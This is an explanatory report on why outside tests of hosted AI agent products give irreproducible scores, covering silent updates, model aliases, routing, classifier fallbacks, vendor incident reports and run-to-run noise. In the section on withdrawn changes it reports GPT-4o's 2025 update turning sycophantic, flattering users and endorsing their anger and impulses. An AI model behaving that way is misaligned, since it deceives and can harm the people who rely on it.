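# Reproducing third-party tests of AI agent products that change without notice

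## What an outside test of a live agent measures

An AI agent is software in which a language model works through a task in a loop. The model reads the task, requests an action such as a web search or a shell command, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it stops and reports back. Agent products are agents that companies sell as a service for writing code, operating websites and handling office work. Outside testers, including academics, benchmark maintainers and prospective buyers, give these products a set of tasks and publish the share that each product solves.

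These scores resemble ordinary software test results but are harder to reproduce, mainly because the agent runs largely on the vendor's computers. The vendor can change it between tests or during one, often without telling anyone. A later tester who gets a different score has several possible explanations and, in many cases, no direct way to tell which is right.

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes an agent as five parts, written (π, M, T, V, E): the model that picks actions, a memory, a set of tools, verifiers that check each proposed action before it is carried out, and the environment the agent acts in. Xu advises testers to evaluate the whole system, not the model alone. A score therefore applies to all five parts together, and a vendor who replaces one of them is, strictly speaking, selling a different agent. Commercial products also have parts that this notation leaves out, which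 can be seen by following a single request.

### The path of one request

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, traced how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, handles a request like "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md".

An outside test of a live agent starts in the app. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line tool, is one surface, meaning one way users reach the product. OpenAI also offers Codex in the cloud and as a code editor extension, and all three use the same core loop. A vendor can release a new version of an app on any day. Testers can usually see that the app has changed, since apps tend to have version numbers and OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex CLI.

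The app contains the scaffold, the software around the model that sets its instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules. (Bolin, like many engineers, calls it a harness.) The scaffold puts several things in front of the programmer's sentence: instructions written for that particular model, a list of tools, a description of the folders the agent may change, any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder. A vendor can rewrite most of this in an update. A tester can read nearly all of the scaffold in Codex CLI, except for the parts that OpenAI's server handles. Bolin explains that the server adds a system message that the client does not control, supplies the web search tool, and condenses long conversations into a partly encrypted form. If an agent runs entirely in the cloud, a tester may see none of the scaffold.

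The scaffold sends the assembled prompt to an endpoint, the address through which software sends requests to a hosted model. A router behind the endpoint decides which model and which machines will answer. The vendor can change the router's rules at will, and testers rarely see which route a request took. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found no provider in its sample whose responses disclose it. The route can also depend on geography. According to Anthropic, Amazon's and Google's clouds offer its Claude models through global endpoints, which send requests wherever there is capacity, and regional endpoints, which keep the data in one area.

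The route ends at a snapshot, one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. The vendor can release a new snapshot or, in principle, change the weights (the numbers that training produces) under an old name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never changes the weights under an existing identifier and gives every updated version a new one. A tester can read the model name returned with a response but has to trust the vendor that it is accurate.

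Filters that inspect the traffic can change which model does the work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, when a safety classifier flags a request to Claude Opus 5.5 as cybersecurity, Claude Code by default re-runs the request on the older Opus 4.8, and the session then stays on that model. This can happen on the first request, because the scaffold also sends material from the user's project. A tester running security tasks could therefore report scores for Opus 5.5 that partly come from Opus 4.8. Claude Code prints a notice in the main conversation when it switches, so a tester who keeps the transcripts can find these cases, but a change to the classifier leaves no such trace. Anthropic warns that routers, classifiers and sampling logic (the rules for drawing each next piece of text from the model's probabilities) can all change while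 the model identifier stays the same, and calls such a change the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently.

The hardware comes last, along with the numerical precision at which the chips store the weights. Lower precision saves money and can alter the output. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has released for anyone to run. The hosting company Together AI serves it in a four-bit format and says so publicly, while Groq, another host, does not disclose the precision it uses.

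The model will probably respond to the programmer first by asking to read the README file. The scaffold reads the file, adds its text to the prompt and sends everything through the chain again. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of such calls before it finishes. One run, meaning one complete attempt at a task or one pass through a set of tasks, therefore passes through the router, filters and hardware many times, and any of them may change during the run. The served system is everything that answers a request at a given moment: the model, scaffold, filters, routing and hardware.

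### Names, aliases and silent updates

Users mostly request a model by a short name, and many short names are aliases, which the vendor can point at different snapshots over time. In July 2026, for example, requests for `gpt-5.6` began to go to `gpt-5.6-sol`, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. In Claude Code, the alias `opus` has meant Opus 4.8, then Opus 5, then Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API. On Microsoft's cloud, it still meant Opus 4.6 after the move to Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's documentation.

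A model's name alone doesn't show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. On Anthropic's API, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers between the two releases. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to lock in one version, but lists a single undated name, `gpt-6-astra`, under a heading that covers both snapshots and aliases. Version pinning means requesting one fixed version and getting it for the whole test, so requesting an alias does not pin the version.

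A silent update is a change to the served system that affects its behaviour and that the vendor does not publicly tie to a named version and date. The definition follows Abraham and Bucknall, who also built a Silent Updates Scorecard to grade vendors' disclosure. Because the definition depends on disclosure, it excludes announced new weights but includes an unannounced change to a filter, even if the weights stay the same.

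Vendors disclose changes mainly in a change log, a dated public list of changes to a product. For example, an entry of 3 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* covers a hidden watermark in text from three existing models, including Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark does not affect meaning or quality. Whether or not a tester would find the same, Anthropic changed the models' output without changing their identifiers, and it disclosed the change.

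*Update Opacity* (2026) argues that announcing every change would bury users in trivial detail, while announcing none would undermine their grounds for relying on the output. Vendors therefore have to choose which changes to log, so a tester cannot treat a missing entry as proof that nothing changed. This selection also makes it harder to maintain what Abraham and Bucknall call the chain of custody, a checkable link from a published evaluation to the system the vendor now serves.

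### The three layers at which changes occur

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes into three layers. The model layer covers changes to the weights, including further training and reduced precision. The system layer covers the vendor's instructions to the model, classifiers, tools, routing, and how much computation the model may use on an answer. The surface layer covers differences between a chat app and an API, and switching from one model to another mid-session.

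OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain an example of each. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API without changing its name. The company did not say what it had altered, but the style changed in both places at once, which is most easily explained by a change to the model layer.

The system-layer example is more awkward for testers. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning in ChatGPT at two settings, because users preferred faster answers. It also accidentally shortened the time at a third setting, Extended, which users choose when they want more reasoning. OpenAI restored Extended on 4 February and explained the changes in the notes that day, but the notes have no entry for 10 January. Anyone who tested ChatGPT at Extended in the 25 days before the fix measured a configuration that OpenAI had not meant to offer.

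An example at the surface layer is OpenAI's March 2026 announcement that paying ChatGPT users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking would get the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which they could not select themselves. A tester who sends a long series of tasks through a paid account is likely to reach that limit.

Pinning a snapshot protects a test against changes to the weights, but not against changes to the thinking time or the fallback model. Agents depend heavily on their scaffold, so much of what affects their results can still change.

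### Three things a score can be about

A test report needs to specify whether a score describes one fixed version of the agent, the product over a period, or what a customer gets today. A fixed version of an agent has to include the scaffold as well as the model snapshot.

Suppose a coding agent solves 70% of a set of tasks when it runs on snapshot A and 60% when it runs on snapshot B, with everything else equal and enough runs to rule out chance. The vendor serves A from 1 March, switches to B on 1 June, and goes back to A on 1 September, keeping the same product name throughout.

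| Claim | On 31 May | On 31 August | On 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot A solves 70% of the tasks | True | True | True |
| The product has averaged 70% since 1 March | True | False (65%) | False (about 65%) |
| A customer gets 70% today | True | False (60%) | True |

A tester who measures 60% in August and accuses the vendor of inflating its spring result is wrong, because that result remains correct for snapshot A. If the vendor responds in August by citing the spring result, buyers learn nothing about the agent then on sale. A tester who measures only in March and September gets 70% both times and misses the summer drop. The 65% average is also accurate, but no version that customers used solved 65% of the tasks.

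Two accurate reports on the same unchanged system can also give very different numbers if they define "solves" differently. The usual measure is pass@1, the probability that an agent solves a task in a single attempt. A stricter one is pass^k, the probability that it solves the task in all of k attempts. If an agent succeeds at a task 70% of the time and the attempts are independent, its pass^4 on that task is 0.7 to the fourth power, or about 24%. In June 2025 OpenAI applied a similarly strict test to its model o3-pro, crediting a question only if the model answered it correctly in all four attempts.

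### Running a test again

A second tester can re-run the same test on the same system to check the first tester's measurement, or repeat it on the system now served to check whether the old score still describes the product. A different score on the current system is not evidence that the first tester made a mistake.

Re-running is the harder of the two. Some APIs let a tester reduce randomness, for instance by setting the sampling temperature to zero. Abraham and Bucknall point out that such controls limit variation within one snapshot but do not guarantee that the snapshot stays in service. Vendors withdraw old snapshots. Anthropic, for example, scheduled the retirement of `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` from its own API for 30 November 2026. Published scores for that version may be sound, but after retirement nobody can check them at the original endpoint.

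Even when a model snapshot is still available, the scaffold may have changed, and testers cannot always pair an old version of one with a new version of the other. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 works only with Claude Code version 2.1.280 or later, so testers cannot use the official app to measure how the model would perform in an older scaffold.

### Four reasons for two different scores

The product may have changed between the tests, at any of the three layers.

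The test conditions may have differed in the time limit, the tools, the scoring rule, or a setting that the tester never changed. For example, Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons, and it defaults to high for Opus 5 and medium for Opus 5.5. A tester who doesn't change it compares the two models at different effort levels. That comparison may be a fair measure of what an ordinary customer gets but misleading about which model is more capable.

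Testers may also have reached different variants of the product on the same day. Before version 2.1.280 of Claude Code, Anthropic gave Pro subscribers Sonnet 5 by default and subscribers to the more expensive Max plan Opus 5. Two people could install the same app, accept every default and test different models. The variant a tester gets can also depend on cloud provider, region and interface.

Finally, the result depends partly on chance. The model samples its words at random and its tools sometimes fail, so its performance varies from run to run.

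These reasons often occur together. If one tester used `opus` through Anthropic's API in the spring and another used it through Microsoft's cloud in the autumn, their scores could differ because of time, provider and luck, and nobody could tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed.

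## What vendors' own incident reports show

A vendor's engineers know what they deployed and when, while outside testers have to guess. The engineers can therefore often match a drop in quality to a particular change. Vendors sometimes publish what they find, usually after users have complained. Anthropic has published two unusually detailed reports, in September 2025 and April 2026.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

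Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three separate changes. The changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building agents) and Claude Cowork (an agent for office work). The API was unaffected, so a tester who used it to send tasks to the same models in those weeks would not have seen the problems.

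The first change was to the default effort setting. Anthropic had launched Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with effort set to high, and some users found that the model reasoned for so long that the app looked frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Its internal tests had already shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic misjudged whether its users cared more about quality or speed, and it restored the high setting on 7 April.

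The second change affected how Claude Code handles the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation, so that on each turn the model has a record of why it made its previous edits and tool calls. Anthropic caches the processed conversation to avoid reprocessing all of it with every request, but clears the cache after a period of inactivity. A user who returns after a long break therefore has to wait, and pay, for the whole conversation to be reprocessed. On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change to reduce that cost. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code would drop the old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full history.

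A bug in Claude Code repeatedly dropped the model's earlier reasoning from conversations. Once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The shortened conversations also no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

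The bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. One of them, a change to how the app displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. An outside benchmark would probably have missed it too, because benchmark scripts tend to start a new session for each task and work without a break. A programmer who returns to a session after lunch would trigger the bug every day.

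The third change was an instruction in the system prompt, the text the vendor places at the start of every conversation. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so on 16 April, the day of its release, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It did not name the evaluation or say whether it meant 3% of the score or three percentage points. Anyone who compared Opus 4.6 in early April with Opus 4.7 in its first four days would have measured the combined effect of a new model and a new prompt.

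The three changes overlapped, and each affected different users. The table shows what a user of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code would have had with default settings.

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Earlier reasoning after an idle hour | Word limits in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | High | Kept | No |
| 4 to 25 March | Medium | Kept | No |
| 26 March to 6 April | Medium | Dropped every turn | No |
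| 7 to 9 April | High | Dropped every turn | No |
| 10 to 15 April | High | Kept | No |
| 16 to 19 April | High | Kept | Yes |
| From 20 April | High | Kept | No |

That makes five different configurations of one product under one model name in less than seven weeks. The actual dates would have varied a little between users, because they had to install a new version of the app (2.1.101) to get the fix for the caching bug.

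Anthropic told users about the effort change in a dialog inside Claude Code, but a tester who runs the product from a script might never see it. Anthropic later added startup notices and a visible effort selector. Most users kept the medium setting even after the notices, so the default was also the typical setting that month.

The other two changes look more like silent updates. Anthropic's account mentions no notice to users about the word limits, and the company could not have announced a bug it had not yet found. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reported for Fortune that before 23 April executives had attributed the complaints to changes meant to reduce waiting times and token use, and had said that both were in the public change log. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that models read and write.) Even if one of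 those entries covered the caching change, it would have described the intended behaviour, not the bug. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who found it deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmarks that used an older one, a point that also applies to outside benchmarks.

### Faults that hit only some requests

In April 2024, users were already complaining that Claude had got worse. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company loaded one unchanging model file onto tens of thousands of identical servers running the same software, and he saw no place where drift could arise. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, preserved the statement.

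By the summer of 2025, Anthropic ran Claude on servers with three kinds of chips (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and sold it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults from that August and September, which affected users of both the API and the apps.

The largest was a routing fault that, from 5 August, sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version with a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). These servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests. The fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, misrouted many more requests, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.

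The rate varied widely by platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000, on Vertex AI. A tester on Vertex AI and a programmer using Claude Code could have reached opposite conclusions about Sonnet 4 on the same afternoon, each correct for the service they used.

The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code had obvious syntax errors. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. It did not affect users of Bedrock or Vertex AI.

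The third fault was in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The serving software draws each token from the most likely candidates. Sorting the probabilities across many chips is slow, so on TPUs Anthropic used an approximate method to find the top candidates. With certain batch sizes and configurations, the compiled code returned completely wrong candidates. A workaround had hidden this fault since December 2024, when engineers added it because the most probable token sometimes vanished. In late August 2025 they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, so they removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler fault.

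Anthropic reported that the behaviour changed with unrelated factors, such as which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, even with full access to its own servers, and reversed the change there as a precaution. An outsider who reruns the prompt from a complaint and gets a good answer therefore learns little about whether the complaint was justified.

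### How a test can miss such a fault

A model might normally solve 70% of a 500-task test that needs one request per task. If 0.8% of requests go to a bad server and all of those fail, its expected score falls to 69.4%. The standard error of a score on 500 tasks is about two percentage points, so the tester could not distinguish this drop from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by comparing two runs, the tester would need roughly 105,000 tasks in each.

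At the peak misrouting rate of 16%, the expected score would fall from 70% to 58.8%. That drop would be easy to notice, but the calculation again assumes that every misrouted request fails. If misrouting lowers the success rate only from 70% to 63%, the score falls by about one point even in the worst hour. Anthropic published the share of requests affected but not how much worse the answers were, so outsiders can't tell which calculation is closer.

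Agents complicate this because one run contains many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about 55% of runs with 100 requests would include at least one misrouted request. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-ups to a misrouted request probably went to the same wrong server. If they always did, 0.8% of runs would be misrouted from start to finish and the rest would be unaffected. A tester with 100 such runs would then have a 45% chance of never seeing the fault. At the 16% rate, a tester with only five runs would still miss it about 42% of the time. Users were more exposed than testers because they kept using the product. About 30% of those who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

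Anthropic's own tests also missed the problems users were reporting. Before a full release, it relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and small trial deployments. The evaluations missed the problems partly because, in the company's words as quoted by Willison (2025), "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes." If a test scores agents only by whether they finish the task, an agent that writes a line with a syntax error, sees the error message and corrects it still earns full marks, though it has probably taken more time and more tokens. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not sent in as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

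Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its production servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who thought this missed the point because the company seemed to lack ordinary unit tests for the sampling code. A unit test checks a small piece of software against a known correct answer. Hearn's objection seems fair for the compiler fault, where engineers could have compared the fast method's candidates with an exact sort. It applies less to the routing fault, since each server may have been working as designed.

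Anthropic disclosed these problems in stages. It first reported a separate problem that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours, as Willison (2025) noted. On 9 September, it added in the status notice *Model output quality* (2025) that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests had been affected from 5 August to 4 September. It gave the 16% figure only in the full report of 17 September. That report also showed that the problem had continued after 4 September, when engineers began to deploy the routing fix. They finished on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September and on Bedrock by 18 September. A tester who relied on the 9 September notice would have wrongly treated results from those two weeks as unaffected.

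### Withdrawn changes at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the model became sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, people who selected GPT-4o in ChatGPT could have received the old model, the new one, the new one with a revised prompt, or the old one again.

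The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process and went ahead. It later concluded that several changes that each looked beneficial may together have caused the sycophancy, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and had not discussed the lack of an announcement.

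In its fuller account, OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes had included too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates from then on. Yet when it shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in ChatGPT in January 2026, it published no note until 4 February. OpenAI may not have thought the promise applied, because it had changed a setting rather than released a new model, but a tester would have needed the notice just as much.

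The evidence on Codex in July 2026 is thinner. *Your Agent Changed Under the Model Name*, a newsletter article by highlearningrate (2026), reports that OpenAI reversed an increase in Codex's context size because it charged customers more usage than intended. OpenAI also rolled back experiments with reasoning effort and adjusted how readily Codex used several agents at once. These details come from an OpenAI engineer's posts on X, not from a formal report. Users recorded a drop in the context window from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens, which means the scaffold has to condense the conversation sooner during long tasks. OpenAI did document one related reversal in the usual way, when version 0.144.2 of Codex restored the earlier prompt for Guardian, a review step, after a regression. A tester who recorded only the model's name would have missed all of these changes, though also recording the app's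 version would have revealed the last.

xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, has twice blamed prompt changes on staff who acted without permission. In February 2025 Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineering lead said that an employee had added the instruction and that the company removed it once users pointed it out, according to the press report *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot on X so that it gave a set response on a political topic. The bot then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

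xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could review every change, according to its statement as VentureBeat quoted it. This gives testers more than most vendors offer. They still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and the May incident began with a change that xAI itself had not approved.

### Requests for Claude Fable 5 that another model answers

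Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has the same kind of fallback as Opus 5.5. At launch, requests that its classifiers flagged as sensitive, for example in cybersecurity or biology, went to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic disclosed this at the time, said it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and promised to tell users whenever it did. Even so, a test score for Fable 5 may partly reflect answers from Opus 4.8.

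The effect also depends on whether the tester uses the app or the API. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the apps switch models automatically, while the API by default blocks the request and returns a reason. A tester running cybersecurity tasks would therefore largely measure Opus 4.8 in the app but record a series of refusals through the API. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis labelled its result to show the fallback, and *Behold Mythos!* lists the entry as Fable 5 at maximum effort "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8."

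The 5% figure is an average over everyone's sessions, and the rate on a particular benchmark can be very different. A set of biology tasks might trigger the classifier nearly every time, while accounting tasks might almost never trigger it. Files and web search results can also trigger it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

The substitute model has also changed. According to Anthropic, by August flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own services on 6 August, with the other cloud platforms to follow. "Fable 5" could therefore score higher on biology tasks in September than in June, even if Fable 5 itself had not changed.

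At first, Anthropic hid one of Fable 5's safeguards from users. In the original system card, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests related to developing frontier language models, without showing users when this happened. Fable 5 itself would answer, but with a modified prompt or altered internal workings. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That share is negligible for a test of general office work, but the safeguard could have affected most of the tasks in a test of machine-learning engineering, and the transcripts would have contained no sign of it.

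Anthropic backed down within two days. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it said that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them, but that it had made the wrong choice. Flagged requests of this kind would now go visibly to Opus 4.8. This was only partly a silent update, because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard with a named model and a date, but a tester could not tell which answers it had affected.

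### What vendors leave out

These accounts contain information that no outsider could have obtained. A tester might have noticed that Claude Code was doing worse in early April 2026, but would probably not have worked out that a cache-saving measure was deleting the model's reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. The admissions are also fairly credible, since they embarrass the companies that made them. The companies' assurances deserve less weight. Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand, but some users suspect that it trimmed idle sessions to save money, and the company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Outsiders can't determine the motive, but the change affects a tester's scores either way.

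The incident reports mostly omit the size of the effects. For the three changes of spring 2026, Anthropic published only one figure, a 3% decline from the word limits. Outsiders reported much larger declines. According to Nolan, Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code, counting defects, security issues and unfinished tasks. The two figures do not contradict each other, because they measure different things and Anthropic's covers only one of the three changes. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found, according to InfoQ, that the agent had moved from researching before it acted towards editing straight away. That is consistent with less reasoning, but her logs were not enough to establish the cause.

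Outsiders also have trouble checking that a vendor has undone a change. A Reddit user said that instructions to be brief were still in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, and InfoQ treated this as confirmed. But the phrase the user quoted, "short and concise", does not appear in the line Anthropic said it had removed. The user and Anthropic could both be right if the prompt contained more than one instruction to be brief.

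Explanations also arrive late. Anthropic published one full account 43 days after the first fault of August 2025 began and another 50 days after the effort change of March 2026. Someone who tested during those weeks would have had to publish without an explanation or wait for one that might never come.

Incident reports also can't show how often products change. Vendors write them about changes that made a product worse and that enough people noticed. They have little reason to report a change that raised scores, although it would spoil a comparison between two test dates just as much. The number of reports also depends on how open a vendor is. Anthropic appears so often here partly because it publishes so much, and a vendor that published nothing would look stable. Estimating how often products change requires regular outside measurements, such as those from an independent tracker that tests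 Claude Code every day.

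## Experiments that repeat identical runs

Repeated tests reveal a change in a product only if its scores differ by more than they normally vary between identical runs. Researchers measure this variation by running one agent on the same tasks many times, holding constant every setting they control. The spread of the scores gives a noise floor, and testers cannot distinguish differences smaller than this from chance.

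### Why an unchanged agent gives different results

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token it knows a score. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-support agent that has four possible next steps, with scores z of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of step i is

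exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ the sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all four steps

where T is the temperature, a setting that makes the draw more or less random.

| Next step | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a clarifying question | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, this agent does something other than look up the order first in about 36% of runs. The model draws its tokens using a random number generator that starts from a number called a seed, so an engineer who fixes the seed and everything else will get the same tokens again. But as Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the seed cannot stop a web page from changing or a request from timing out.

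Identical runs often differ even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the token with the highest score. This happens because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer gets 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but gets 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost the same score, a difference in the last digit can decide which one the software picks. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that changing load, and therefore batch size, is the main reason hosted models answer inconsistently. A tester's result can thus depend slightly on how many other customers are using the service.

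*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of the same work, reports that one prompt sent 1,000 times produced 80 different outputs on standard serving software, but only one after engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them. The rewritten calculations are slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its version, down from 61.5% for the original. People who host a model themselves can accept that slowdown, and with a fixed seed they can also repeat runs at temperatures above 0. Customers of a hosted product cannot change the serving software. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that rounding shifts the probabilities from which the software draws, so rounding probably matters at higher temperatures too.

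A small difference between two runs of an agent can grow, because the agent acts on what it writes and then reads the result. In a chatbot, a different token may only change the phrasing. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces this growth in two runs of one model at temperature 0. The task was to add a method to a class called Paginator in Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, studied the code more widely and solved the task.

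Identical runs diverge early. For one model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, half of the pairs of runs had diverged by the fifth token at temperature 1. Runs still diverged at temperature 0, but the median split came at the 56th token, which is early in a run of thousands of tokens.

Long office tasks give identical runs more room to diverge. In *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents worked across several business applications through a web browser and received partial credit for each correct result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one human-resources task three times and scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679 out of 1. On another task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time, so consistent scores don't necessarily mean good performance. Shi and colleagues reset the applications to the same state before each run and attribute the spread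 to early choices that use up the agent's limited number of steps. The reset rules out leftovers from earlier runs, but not a change on Anthropic's servers between Claude's attempts.

### Sixty thousand attempts at the same coding tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 coding tasks taken from real issues in open-source projects. Automated tests decide whether the agent has solved each task. The researchers combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

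The researchers ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, on their own servers. They used the third model, Devstral-2, through the API of its maker, Mistral. One scaffold, nano-agent, was their own minimal design. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features and had been used to train DeepSWE-preview. The table gives the mean score over ten runs and the standard deviation (SD) between runs.

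| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

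The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setting. For example, Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4% on R2E-Gym. Someone who ran it ten times and reported the best result would have overstated its average by 2.5 points, which is about the size of many published improvements.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six rows and increased it in four. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points on one scaffold and 15 on the other. A tester who chooses temperature 0 to get repeatable results may therefore measure a weaker agent with just as much noise.

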